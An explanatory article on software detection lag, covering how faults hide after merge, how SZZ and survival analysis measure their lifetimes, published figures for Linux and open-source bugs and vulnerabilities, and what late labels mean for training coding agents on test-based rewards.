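# How long software defects stay hidden, and whether coding agents can learn from them

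## How a merged change turns out to be faulty later

A latent defect is a fault in a program's merged code that nobody has noticed yet. For example, a developer adds a feature, the new code passes its tests, and colleagues approve it, but weeks or years later somebody discovers that it was wrong from the start. Software teams have always had to live with this delay, and it now also affects the training of coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit it and run tools to complete a programming task. Developers train these agents largely by scoring their attempts, and the score usually depends on tests that run as soon as the attempt ends, so a fault discovered months later doesn't change it.

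### From commit to incident

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a folder that also stores every file's full history. GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, defines a commit in its glossary as an individual change to a file or set of files. Each commit has its own identifier and a record of who made it and when. To add commits to the shared version of the code, their author opens a pull request, a proposal that other people can discuss and then accept or reject. In a review, colleagues read the change and either approve it or ask for more work. Automated tests also run, each a small program that feeds the code a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the reviewers approve and the tests pass, somebody merges the change, making it part of the code that everyone else builds on.

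Passing tests and review does not prove a change correct. A test covers the inputs its author thought of. In the Linux kernel project, according to the documentation's *Submitting patches*, a reviewer's approval means that the reviewer considers the change worthwhile and knows of no issue that argues against including it, but does not guarantee that it will work in any given situation.

Someone who finds a problem after a merge files a bug report, which many projects call an issue. The team may respond with a revert, which is a new commit that undoes an old one, or with a fix, and then close the report. Mozilla's *Bug Statuses* defines a reopened bug as one that the team marked as resolved but later decided was not. An incident is a failure that disrupts a running service so badly that engineers must respond at once. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues at Google, recommends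 alarms that react to what customers experience rather than to the system's internal behaviour. This is sensible advice for catching outages quickly, but such an alarm cannot go off for a fault that has not yet affected anyone.

### Five moments in the life of a defect

Suppose an agent is asked to speed up the part of an accounting program that adds up invoices. Its new code is fast and passes every test, and the team merges it into the main version on 1 March. But all the tests use invoices in a single currency. When an invoice mixes euros and dollars, the new code adds the amounts without first converting them, as the old code did. This is a regression, meaning that something that worked before the change no longer works. No customer has such an invoice until 20 May, when the program prints a wrong total without any error message. The customer notices while closing the month's books and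 reports the problem on 2 June. Two days later a developer traces it to the agent's commit, and the team merges a fix on 9 June.

| Moment | Date | Days since merge |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 March | 0 |
| First triggering | 20 May | 80 |
| Report | 2 June | 93 |
| Tracing to the cause | 4 June | 95 |
| Repair | 9 June | 100 |

Detection lag is the time from the merge of a faulty change to the first report or discovery of the fault. Here it is 80 + 13 = 93 days, which excludes the seven days of tracing and repair. *BISCEPTER* (2026), a study of large system software, also measures up to the bug report, but in commits instead of days. The definition includes discovery because someone can find a fault before it causes a failure. If a developer had spotted the missing conversion while reading the code on 10 April, the lag would have been 40 days and the fault would never have been triggered.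 Real lags range from one day to more than eleven years, according to figures by Cabral and colleagues quoted in *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023).

The gap between introduction and triggering has a standard explanation in Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, who separate a fault from an error and an error from a failure. The missing conversion is the fault. The wrong sum in the computer's memory is the error, and the wrong figure on the customer's invoice is the failure. A fault stays dormant until some input activates it, and most of the faults that remain in large, complex software need a rare combination of internal state and outside requests. (Avižienis and colleagues keep the word "latent" for undetected errors. Researchers who study code histories apply it to the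 faults themselves, as *Latent Mutants* (2025) does, and "latent defect" follows that usage: the invoice fault is latent until 2 June, although it first became active on 20 May.)

The event that activates a bug can be harmless in itself. *The Bug Waited 26 Days* (2026), a personal blog post that retells an account by the content-delivery company Fastly, describes a bug that went out with a software deployment on 12 May 2021. On 8 June a customer made a valid configuration change that met the bug's exact conditions, and 85% of Fastly's network began to return errors. Fastly noticed within a minute, so almost all of the detection lag was the 27 days before the first failure (the title is one day short). A change elsewhere in the system can also activate a bug. In a Cloudflare outage report that Willison (2025) excerpts, a new database permission doubled the size of an input file, which then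 exceeded the size limit of the software that read it. It is harder to say which change was faulty in such a case than in the invoice example.

Some faults are found by fuzzers, programs that feed software generated inputs until something crashes. Google runs one called Syzbot continuously on the Linux kernel. *SyzRetrospector* (2024) gives each Syzbot bug a "guilty" date, when the fault entered the code, a "revealing" date, when the fuzzer first became able to reach it, and a "finding" date. In a pilot sample of 20 bugs, the average delay from guilty to finding date was 405 days, and the fuzzer could reach the bugs for only 74 of those days. More hours of the same fuzzing would not have removed the rest of the delay, because the fuzzer could not yet reach the bugs.

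Developers start tracing a defect from the evidence the failure left. They can look up which commit last changed each line with Git's "blame" feature, or test older versions to find the first that fails, which the git bisect command does by repeatedly halving the range of suspects. In the Linux kernel, the developer who fixes the defect then adds a "Fixes:" line that names the introducing commit, the recorded change that first put the defect into the code. The visible symptom can mislead developers about where the defect is. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) examined 6,946 fixed Syzbot bugs and found that 10.3% of the fixes were outside the directory where the crash occurred. In one case, the kernel crashed while reading the options for mounting a disk, but the fault was two subsystems away in the security layer.

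Developers may also fix a bug before tracing it to the change that introduced it, or never trace it at all. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) points out that a practitioner who knows how to fix a bug does not always understand how it came about, and the paper's method starts from the finished fix. Tracing hardly matters to the customer, but anyone who wants to learn from the mistake needs it, because without it nothing links the bug report to the change, or the agent, that caused the bug.

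The repair date can also be uncertain, because a fix is itself a change and can be faulty. At least 4.1% of the fixes that Bai and colleagues studied repaired an earlier fix in the same collection.

### Bugs, security flaws and maintainability debt

The invoice fault is a functional bug, meaning that the program does something other than what it should. Functional bugs usually become noticeable once something triggers them, because a page fails to load or a total comes out wrong. But some stay hidden even after they are triggered. Google's model incident report, the fictional *Example Postmortem*, describes a search service that leaks a little memory or some other resource whenever a search term is missing from its index. These failures are normally too rare for anyone to notice. Then a newly discovered sonnet leads many people to search for a word that Shakespeare had never used before,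 and the service collapses.

Ordinary use may never reveal a security flaw. Suppose that the agent's code had instead let anyone read a stranger's invoice by changing a number in the web address. Honest customers would go on seeing the right invoices for years. The flaw comes to light when someone looks for it, and an attacker who finds it may not report it. Even a reported flaw can take time to become public. The Linux kernel's documented process is for contributors to send fixes for exploitable bugs to a private address, with a short embargo allowed for severe ones. The first report also may not show what kind of bug it describes. About a quarter of the kernel reports in Bai and colleagues' data showed a mild-looking symptom, such as a warning or a hang. For 10.8% of those, the eventual fix edited code related to memory safety, a common source of serious vulnerabilities.

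Maintainability debt is the extra work that a change creates for people who later modify the same code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of how researchers score AI-written code, notes that a program may behave correctly but still be hard to understand. Suppose the agent gets the currency conversion right but copies the rule into four files instead of calling the existing routine. The code works, but when the rule changes in September, a developer loses an afternoon finding all four copies. A year later, another developer misses one while updating the rule. This causes a functional bug, and the commit that introduced it is the later edit, not the agent's. No single day clearly counts as the day the team discovered the debt, so detection lag does not apply to it. A count of corrective maintenance, meaning later changes that repair faults (bug fixes, security fixes and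 reverts), would also miss the lost afternoon.

### How a coding agent learns, and when it gets its score

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine what text it is likely to produce next. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights by having the model attempt tasks and scoring its attempts. A task might be a bug report from a real project, together with a copy of the code as it stood at the time. The model reads files, runs commands, edits code and submits the result. A program then gives the attempt a number, the reward, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make behaviour from well-rewarded attempts more likely. The trainers repeat this process many times and periodically save the weights. Each saved version is called a checkpoint.

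The reward for training a coding agent normally comes from tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how real pull requests are turned into training tasks. An automated pipeline separates a merged pull request into the fix and its accompanying tests, restores the repository to its state before the fix, and checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent then has to write its own fix. *SWE-Master* (2026) sets the reward at 1 if the agent's patch passes every test that the repair should turn from failing to passing and every test that passed before and should still pass, and at 0 otherwise. The second group of tests guards against regressions only in the behavior those tests cover.

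Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If the model tries the invoice task eight times and three attempts pass, the average reward is 3/8 = 0.375, so each passing attempt scores 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each failing one scores −0.375. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the size of these numbers but not their sign.) If one of the three passing attempts has a latent defect, such as a missing currency conversion, it still gets the same +0.625 as the two correct ones. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of test feedback, which cannot effectively distinguish between two attempts that both succeed. Because the faulty attempt's score is positive, the update makes the model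 more likely to write the code that way next time.

Trainers have good reasons to compute the reward when the attempt ends. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) argues that it is hard to judge whether any single step in a long programming task was right, whereas a passing test suite is measurable. Tests also need no human judge, which matters at the scale of Qwen3-Coder, which trained across 20,000 parallel environments according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to learn more from each attempt by restarting it from intermediate points to estimate how much individual steps contributed, but they still judge those steps by the result at the end.

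Many training methods also rely on on-policy data, which are attempts made by the same version of the model that is being updated. The weights change with every update, so a reward that took 93 days would describe a model that the trainers had long since moved past. Waiting longer would also reveal nothing about a training attempt, because late evidence exists only for changes that people put to use. The attempt takes place in a disposable copy of the repository, where nobody merges the patch and no customer sends it an invoice in two currencies.

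Such evidence is a late label, meaning a verdict of faulty or sound that arrives after the training or evaluation episode has ended. Researchers who predict defects in commits call this problem "verification latency". Sahar, Bangash and colleagues (2022), in *IRJIT*, describe the usual workaround, which is to treat a commit as clean if no defect appears within a set waiting time, and to correct the label if one turns up later.

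Finding out months later whether a merged change was faulty might still help developers make a coding agent better, or at least safer to rely on. They could train on the result directly, although by 2 June a newer checkpoint may well have replaced the one that wrote the invoice code. They could use past results to predict which new changes will go wrong, or build tests that trigger within an hour the failure that a customer would otherwise meet in May. They could also leave the training alone and use the results to decide which work to give an agent and how closely to check it. Each of these depends on knowing how long defects stay hidden, which is harder to measure than the exact dates in the invoice example suggest.

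## How detection lag is measured

Software projects record when a defect was fixed and sometimes when it was reported, but not when it entered the code, because nobody noticed it at the time. Researchers reconstruct that date from the code's history and often get it wrong. Even with perfect dates, the average lag would be too short, because a list of known defects leaves out those that are still hidden.

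### Tracing a fix back to its cause

Most studies find introducing commits with a method called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It takes in a project's code history and bug reports, and returns a set of suspected introducing commits for each fix. It has four steps:

1. Find the fixes. SZZ looks for commit messages that contain the number of a bug report, then checks the match, for example by asking whether the team closed that report as fixed.
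2. List the lines that each fix deleted or changed.
3. Run git blame on the version just before the fix, to get the last commit that changed each of those lines.
4. Drop most commits that are newer than the bug report, since they can't have caused a bug that somebody had already reported.

Suppose the faulty line in the invoice program was `total += amount`, and the fix replaced it with `total += convert(amount)`. Git blame traces the old line to the agent's commit of 1 March. The bug report came on 2 June, which gives the correct lag of 93 days.

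Defects often have no report date. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) collected 1,930 fixes in which the developer had named the commit that introduced the bug, and only 212 referred to a valid bug report. Many studies therefore measure lag up to the date of the fix. By that measure, the lag in the invoice example would be 100 days.

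Bug reports introduce errors because people file feature requests and documentation problems as bugs. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with SZZ*, examined 38 Apache projects and found that about 43% of the reports labelled as bugs were something else. SZZ also matched some commits to the wrong report. As a result, only about half of the commits it identified as bug fixes were correct, and it missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

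Git blame can also return the wrong commit, because the last commit to change a line is not always the one that made it faulty. Suppose a colleague renames `amount` to `net_amount` in the invoice file on 15 April. Git blame now returns the colleague's commit, the measured lag shrinks to 48 days, and the agent's change appears correct. Moving a line can have the same effect, unless the user tells git blame to follow moves. Later variants of SZZ skip changes to comments, formatting and (in Java only) refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Another approach is to trace the changed lines further back through their history. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 17,552 Linux fixes for which SZZ had failed, and found the true introducing commit in that older history for 17.7% of them. But this method also returns every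 other commit in the history as a suspect.

A fix that only adds lines gives git blame nothing to trace. This is typical of faults of omission, where the mistake is something the code fails to do, such as checking that a value exists before using it. If the developer had repaired the invoice program by inserting a new line, `amount = convert(amount)`, above the sum, SZZ would have returned no commit at all. In Lyu and Kang's Linux data, 17.47% of fixes remove no line. Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *SZZBench*, built small artificial repositories in which the right answer is known, and none of the nine tool configurations they tested solved any of the 17 cases about omissions and deletions. (Artificial cases reveal which situations defeat a tool, but not how common those situations are.)

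Sometimes the cause isn't in the file that the fix changes. In one Linux case, a commit changed a constant that several files shared, so each file needed a unit conversion, but the author forgot one. The later fix edited only that file, which the introducing commit had not changed. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that git blame can't find nearly a quarter of the commits that introduced defects in Linux, either for this reason or because the fix deleted no lines.

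### How often the tracing goes wrong

Researchers score tracing methods against cases where developers have named the introducing commit, as Linux developers do in "Fixes:" lines, or where researchers have checked it by hand. Precision is the share of the commits a method returns that are correct, and recall is the share of the true introducing commits that it finds.

| Test data | Method | Precision | Recall | Source |
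|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,115 fixes from many GitHub projects | Original SZZ | 0.39 | 0.69 | Rosa and colleagues |
| Same | SZZ, keeping only the latest suspect | 0.66 | 0.57 | Rosa and colleagues |
| 1,500 Linux fixes | Original SZZ | 0.45 | 0.58 | Lyu and colleagues (2026) |
| Same | AgentSZZ | 0.79 | 0.71 | Lyu and colleagues (2026) |
| 241 Apache fixes | Original SZZ | 0.25 | 0.44 | Lyu and colleagues (2026) |
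| Same | AgentSZZ | 0.72 | 0.45 | Lyu and colleagues (2026) |
| 100 Linux fixes, September 2025 to January 2026 | Original SZZ | 0.54 | 0.59 | *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* |
| Same | SZZ-Agent | 0.81 | 0.80 | *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* |

All these tests start from a known fix, so the errors that Herbold and colleagues found come on top.

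AgentSZZ and SZZ-Agent both use language models that can search a repository. AgentSZZ normally starts with git blame, but can then look up a function's history or search other files. In one case, git blame returned a refactoring commit, but AgentSZZ went on to find the real cause, introduced in another file four years before the fix. SZZ-Agent can also run a binary search through a file's history, with the model judging at each step whether the bug is already there. The 100 recent Linux fixes date from after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The results are a large improvement on twenty years of SZZ variants, but about one answer in five is still wrong on Linux, and recall on the Apache fixes barely changed. Apache bugs more often have several introducing commits, and AgentSZZ tends to identify just one.

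What do these errors do to the measured lag? Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, checked this on 1,171 security vulnerabilities with known introducing commits. The true average time from introduction to fix was 1,248 days. An earlier study had used the latest commit that git blame returned, and this rule made the average 347 days too short. Alexopoulos and colleagues instead took a weighted average of the dates:

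estimated date = Σ bᵢdᵢ / Σ bᵢ

Here dᵢ is the date of commit i, and bᵢ is the number of times git blame returned it. If blame traces three lines of the invoice program to 1 March (day 0) and one to 15 April (day 45), the estimate is (3 × 0 + 1 × 45) / 4, or about day 11. That gives a lag of 82 days, which is much closer to 93 days than the 48 days measured from the latest commit. On the real vulnerabilities, the method overestimated the average lag by 117 days.

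The errors for single vulnerabilities were much bigger, with a standard deviation of more than 900 days. They partly cancel in an average, and Alexopoulos and colleagues only report averages over at least 20 cases. But averaging doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether one particular change by an agent was faulty. Even two versions of SZZ can give different answers about which change introduced a defect. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenSSL security fix for which the original method, which stops at the previous edit, identified one introducing commit, and a variant that follows lines back to their origin identified another.

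### A changed line is not always a faulty line

SZZ treats the lines that a fix removes as the faulty ones, but developers often change other things at the same time. Rosa and colleagues describe a fix that added a missing "else" branch and also deleted two lines unrelated to the bug. SZZ could trace only the deleted lines. In another project, the developer fixed a bug by editing line 289, although the fault was in line 290.

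Studies of agent-written code often work forwards instead, following each merged line until a later commit changes or deletes it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) does this by replaying later commits and checking the result with git blame. This method needs no bug report, and it catches changes that nobody described as fixes. But a line can also change for reasons unrelated to defects, such as a new feature or a rename. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites research in which up to 15.5% of updates to methods (named blocks of code) were inessential, such as renames. Its own re-analysis shows that measurement choices can decide whether an agent's code seems to last longer than human code.

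Xia and Miller therefore sort the later commits by purpose to identify corrective maintenance, using file types, keywords and, in unclear cases, a language model. This helps, but it classifies whole commits. If a developer fixes the currency conversion by rewriting a twelve-line function in which only one line was wrong, all twelve lines count as having needed correction.

### What an average over known defects leaves out

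Imagine that an agent's developers could trace every fault perfectly. They merge 1,000 of the agent's changes on the same day, and 100 of these are faulty. Let the lags follow an exponential distribution, meaning that each hidden fault has the same chance of coming to light every day, however old it is. (Alexopoulos and colleagues found that this distribution fits most vulnerability lifetimes well.) If the median lag is 90 days, the share of faults found by day t is

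F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/90)

and the true average lag is 90 / ln 2, or about 130 days. The average is longer than the median because a few faults stay hidden for a very long time.

| Days since merge | Faults found | Faults still hidden | Average lag of the faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 95 | 3 days |
| 30 | 21 | 79 | 14 days |
| 90 | 50 | 50 | 40 days |
| 180 | 75 | 25 | 70 days |
| 365 | 94 | 6 | 106 days |

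After 90 days the developers know of 50 faults, whose average lag is 40 days, less than a third of the true figure. The average is too low because a fault with a lag of 200 days can't have been found yet. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, meaning that observation ended before the fault was found, so its lag is known only to be longer than 90 days. Entering 90 days for each of the 50 hidden faults raises the average only to 65 days.

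In practice, the developers can't count the hidden faults. After 90 days, they see 950 changes with no known fault, of which 900 are sound and 50 are faulty. If they label all 950 as clean, they mislabel half of the faulty changes, which matters to anyone who trains a model on those labels.

### Survival curves, hazard ratios and competing risks

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and the methods they use are known as survival analysis. The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the share of changes that reach a given age without a known fault:

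S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over all days tᵢ up to t on which a fault came to light

Here dᵢ is the number of changes in which a fault was found at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number observed up to that age without a known fault. In a sample of ten changes, one proves faulty on day 20, so the curve drops to 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Four others are so new that their observation ends on day 40. On day 60, one of the remaining five proves faulty, and the curve drops to 0.9 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.72. Counting two faults in ten changes would give 0.80, because it treats the four new changes as if they had reached day 60 without a fault. The estimate assumes that changes observed for a short time are as likely to be faulty as the rest.

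For the 1,000 changes, the curve falls to 0.95 after 90 days and 0.925 after 180, then levels off at 0.90 because 900 changes have no fault. But the first 90 days don't show where it will level off. If 200 changes were faulty and the median lag were 217 days, the developers would know of 18 faults after 30 days and 50 after 90, almost the same as with 100 faulty changes. After a year they would know of 138 instead of 94. With a short observation window, developers can't distinguish an agent that introduces few faults from one that introduces many faults that take longer to detect.

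To compare two groups, such as agent changes and human changes, researchers often use the hazard. This is the chance per day that a fault comes to light in a change of age t, given that none has so far. The hazard ratio is

HR = h_A(t) / h_B(t)

A hazard ratio of 1.5 means that, among changes of the same age with no known fault, one from group A is 50% more likely than one from group B to have its first fault found that day. If 5% of group B's changes have a known fault after 90 days, then 1 − 0.95^1.5, or 7.4%, of group A's do. The Cox model is the usual way to estimate the ratio, and its basic form assumes that the ratio is the same at every age.

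This assumption can fail. Suppose two agents each write 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty. One agent's faults cause crashes and have a median lag of 30 days, while the other's produce wrong numbers without an error message and have a median lag of 90 days. After 30 days, people have found 50 of the first agent's faults and 21 of the second's. The hazard ratio makes the first agent look worse, although both made equally many mistakes and most teams would prefer the faults they notice sooner.

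Some faults disappear before anyone finds them. One Linux vulnerability that Alexopoulos and colleagues describe entered the code in 2015. About a year later, a developer removed it while tidying up, apparently without realising that it was a security problem. Another commit brought it back six months after that, and only then did somebody find and fix it. Tidying up was a competing risk, an event that prevents the one of interest from happening. The cumulative incidence takes this into account:

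CIFₖ(t) = Σ S(tᵢ₋₁) × dₖᵢ/nᵢ, summed over all event days tᵢ up to t

This is the share of cases in which event k has happened by day t, before any competing event. S is now the share in which no event of any kind has happened yet, and dₖᵢ counts only events of kind k. Suppose that developers replace the 100 faulty changes during ordinary rewrites, at the same daily rate as people discover the faults. People will then have discovered about 38 faults after 90 days instead of 50, and will eventually discover only 50 of the 100. A Kaplan-Meier curve that treats the rewritten changes as censored would still give 50 after 90 days, which would be correct only if there were no rewrites. Xia and Miller use a related method, Fine-Gray regression, to compare how often lines written by agents and by humans end in a bug fix when they could also end in a new feature or a refactoring.

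### Why newer code looks safer

Suppose a team merged 1,000 changes from an older model 180 days ago and 1,000 from a newer model 30 days ago. Each model wrote 100 faulty changes, with the same median lag of 90 days. The team now knows of 75 faults from the older model and 21 from the newer one. The newer model looks more than three times as safe only because its faults have had less time to be discovered.

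To correct for this, the team compares both models at the same age. It looks up how many of the older model's faults people had found when its changes were 30 days old, which is also 21. The correction can reverse a ranking. If the newer model had written 150 faulty changes, people would have found about 31 of them after 30 days. That is far fewer than 75, but about 50% more than the 21 found for the older model at the same age.

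Kaplan-Meier curves make this comparison automatically because they plot faults against age rather than calendar date. But the newer model's curve stops at 30 days, so the team has to ignore 54 of the older model's 75 known faults and learns nothing about faults that take longer than a month to appear. Changes of the same age may also have been checked under different conditions. If the team bought a better bug-finding tool last month, it has used the tool on the newer model's changes from their first day, but on the older model's only later.

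### Faults turn up where people look

People find more faults in code that they use, audit or attack more. Two projects might each have 100 hidden faults, but one has millions of users and a median lag of 30 days, while the other has few users and a median lag of 180 days. After 90 days, people will have found about 88 faults in the popular project and 29 in the obscure one. Comparing the projects at the same age doesn't correct for this, so an agent that mostly works on popular software will look worse than an equally careful agent that works on obscure software.

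This is why security researchers distrust raw counts of vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues point to evidence that any fall in the discovery rate may come from people searching less rather than from the code running out of flaws. They argue that this bias affects lifetimes less than counts. That seems right, but it still affects lifetimes, since the extra users in the two imaginary projects changed only the lag.

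Record-keeping has a similar effect. Linux developers labelled fewer than 200 fixes with the commit that introduced the bug in 2013, and have labelled 11,000 to 13,000 a year since 2019. Much of this increase in traceable bugs reflects the spread of the labelling habit among developers.

Comparing agent and human changes within the same repository removes part of the bias, because both have the same users and roughly the same reviewers. Some bias can remain, since a team may give its agent the minor features that few customers use. Another option is to search all the code equally hard. Xia and Miller run the same security scanners on the files in every commit, before and after the change, regardless of who wrote it. The results don't depend on how many customers a project has, but the scanners find only the kinds of flaw that their rules describe, which are unlikely to include a missing currency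 conversion.

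## How long bugs and security flaws stay hidden

Developers of open-source software find many of their ordinary bugs within a few months. The typical known security flaw stays in the code for more than a year, and in some large programs for about three years. These figures come from code written mostly by people. The studies measure the time until a defect is fixed rather than found, so they somewhat overstate how long defects stay hidden.

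### Ordinary bugs

*Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Cabral, Minku and colleagues, 2019) studied ten GitHub projects, picked at random from those with long and busy histories, and used SZZ to trace bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs. By this method, 17% to 28% of commits had introduced a defect, depending on the project. The table gives the number of days until developers had fixed a quarter, half and three quarters of the known defects.

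| Project | A quarter fixed | Half fixed | Three quarters fixed | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 2 | 15 | 140 | 2,078 |
| Camel | 2 | 29 | 266 | 3,346 |
| Fabric8 | 5 | 40 | 154 | 1,110 |
| Broadleaf | 5 | 43 | 286 | 2,906 |
| Nova | 20 | 97 | 268 | 2,355 |
| Neutron | 30 | 103 | 272 | 2,079 |
| NPM | 22 | 113 | 364 | 2,379 |
| JGroups | 10 | 117 | 592 | 3,821 |
| Tomcat | 11 | 201 | 871 | 4,210 |
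| Spring Integration | 75 | 417 | 1,030 | 3,542 |

Cabral and colleagues describe the medians as typically close to or below 90 days. Only four of the ten are below 90, and another four are between 97 and 117. The lags also vary widely within a single project. Camel's developers fixed a quarter of their defects within two days, but another quarter took almost nine months or longer. SZZ's errors will have made some of these lags look too short.

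The largest recent count covers the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) collected 125,183 pairs of a bug fix and the commit that introduced the bug. The introducing commits were named by developers in each fix's "Fixes:" line, not inferred with git blame. The average time from introduction to fix was 2.1 years, and the median was 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57% of the bugs within a year, but 13.5% took more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. The analysis appeared on a venture fund's blog without peer review, and it covers only the roughly 28% of fixes that have a usable "Fixes:" line.

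Qu first ran the same analysis on fixes from 2025 alone, which gave an average of 2.8 years and a median of 1.0. Qu thinks a backlog of old bugs inflated these numbers. That may be right, but the full-history average is also too low, because the kernel's Git history begins in April 2005. A bug fixed in 2015 could have a recorded lag of at most ten years, however old it was.

### Security flaws

A publicly disclosed security flaw normally gets an identifier, called a CVE number, and an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Some entries link to the commit that fixed the flaw, and researchers can trace the flaw back from there.

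Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, followed such links for 3,094 flaws in 682 open-source projects. They dated each flaw from the most recent commit that had touched the repaired lines, a method that Alexopoulos and colleagues later found underestimates lifetimes by almost a year on average. Even so, half of the projects had a median lifetime above 438 days, and a third of all the flaws had been in the code for more than three years. The oldest, in the network login system Kerberos, had been there for over 21 years. About 6.5% of the flaws appeared to have lasted less than ten days, but when Li and Paxson inspected these by hand, they found that the flaws were older and that someone had recently edited the same code.

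*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, by Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, covers 3,663 flaws in 1,096 GitHub projects. The researchers think a flaw often builds up over several commits, and they measure its lifetime from the last one, when the flaw is complete. This gives a median of 511 days and a mean of 948. For the 61% of flaws with more than one contributing commit, the first came 1,520 days before the last on average, so measuring from the first would roughly double the mean. Some of those early commits were wrongly linked to a flaw, though. When the researchers checked a sample of commits by hand, only 68% had contributed to the flaw.

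The longest lags are in big, old programs written in C and C++. Alexopoulos and colleagues applied their weighted-average method to 5,914 flaws in 11 such projects and found a median of 1,078 days and a mean of 1,501. Project averages ranged from 758 days for Chromium, the code Google's browser is based on, to 3,169 for the network monitor tcpdump.

*Security bug lifetime* (Kees Cook, 2016) measured how long security flaws lasted in the Linux kernel, from the release that first contained each flaw to the release that fixed it. It used records in which Ubuntu's security team had identified the commits that introduced and fixed each flaw. Across 557 flaws from 2011 to 2016, the average lifetime was about five years, close to what Jonathan Corbet of the Linux news site LWN had found in 2010. One of Cook's readers plotted the individual lifetimes and found that the most common was under a year,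 with a second peak in the eighth year, so relatively few flaws lasted close to the average.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found an average of only 3.6 years for 885 kernel flaws from the same Ubuntu records. One likely reason is that they left out flaws traced to the first commit in the kernel's Git history, since the true date of introduction is unknown. Cook kept these flaws and counted them from 2005. Many bugs are this old. According to Corbet (2025), in *Development statistics for 6.17*, developers have named that first commit in 657 fixes, more than any other. Leaving out the oldest flaws lowers the average. Counting them from 2005 still understates how long they stayed hidden, so the true average for Cook's sample is probably above five years.

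### Why the figures don't line up

| Study | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median | Mean | Long lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabral and colleagues | Defects in 10 GitHub projects | Commit found by SZZ | Fix | 15 to 417 days, by project | Not given | Longest 4,210 days |
| Qu | 125,183 Linux kernel bugs | Commit named by developer | Fix | 0.7 years | 2.1 years | 13.5% over 5 years |
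| Li and Paxson | 3,094 security flaws, 682 projects | Latest commit to touch the repaired lines | Fix | 438 days (middle project) | Not given | A third over 3 years |
| Iannone and colleagues | 3,663 security flaws, 1,096 projects | Last contributing commit | Last fix | 511 days | 948 days | Longest 7,568 days |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,914 security flaws, 11 C/C++ projects | Estimated from all suspected commits | Last fix | 1,078 days | 1,501 days | 10% over 3,520 days |
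| Cook | 557 Linux kernel security flaws | First release with the flaw | Release with the fix | Not given | About 5 years | Not given |

Much of the difference between Iannone's median of 511 days and Alexopoulos's 1,078 may come from when each team started counting. The projects also differ in age, and a flaw can't be older than the program that contains it. The two medians therefore don't show that security flaws became twice as hard to find between one study and the next.

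The studies also weight their samples differently. Li and Paxson's 438 days is the median of the project medians, so a small plug-in with one flaw counts as much as the Linux kernel. Alexopoulos and colleagues count every flaw equally, and 77% of the flaws in their sample come from Linux, Firefox and Chromium. Averaging the medians of their 11 projects instead raises the result from 1,078 days to 1,731. Most flaws never enter any of these samples. Iannone and colleagues could use fewer than 3% of the 142,546 database entries they started with, mainly because the rest had no link to a fix on GitHub.

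In the Linux kernel, security flaws appear to stay hidden longer than ordinary bugs. The average is 2.1 years for Qu's bugs, only 158 of which have a CVE number, and 4.7 years for the security flaws in Alexopoulos and colleagues' data. Some of this gap is probably real, because ordinary use doesn't reveal most security flaws. But Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that developers often fix a bug before the next release, in which case nobody requests a CVE number. A list of CVEs therefore leaves out many of the flaws that developers caught quickly.

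### What keeps a defect hidden

A bug that is rarely triggered can stay hidden for nearly two decades. In August 2006, a kernel developer fixed a deadlock (operations stuck waiting for each other) in the code that filters network traffic, but introduced another bug. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using an object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. In one unusual case, the new code raised the count twice but lowered it only once, so the kernel never freed the memory. Another developer fixed this in August 2025, 19 years later. To reproduce the bug, he had to run a particular test script in a loop for about 20 minutes.

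Race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, have the same problem. In Qu's data they took an average of 5.1 years to fix, compared with 2.2 years for null dereferences, in which the program follows a pointer that leads nowhere and usually crashes.

The 19-year bug also had no obvious symptom. It wasted a little memory each time it was triggered, and an administrator would have noticed only when the system could no longer shut down part of its network. Even a serious security flaw may cause no symptoms. Li and Paxson found almost no correlation between a flaw's severity score and its lag (ρ = −0.062, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean more severe flaws always had shorter lags). This makes sense because the score measures what an attacker could do with the flaw, which legitimate users never see.

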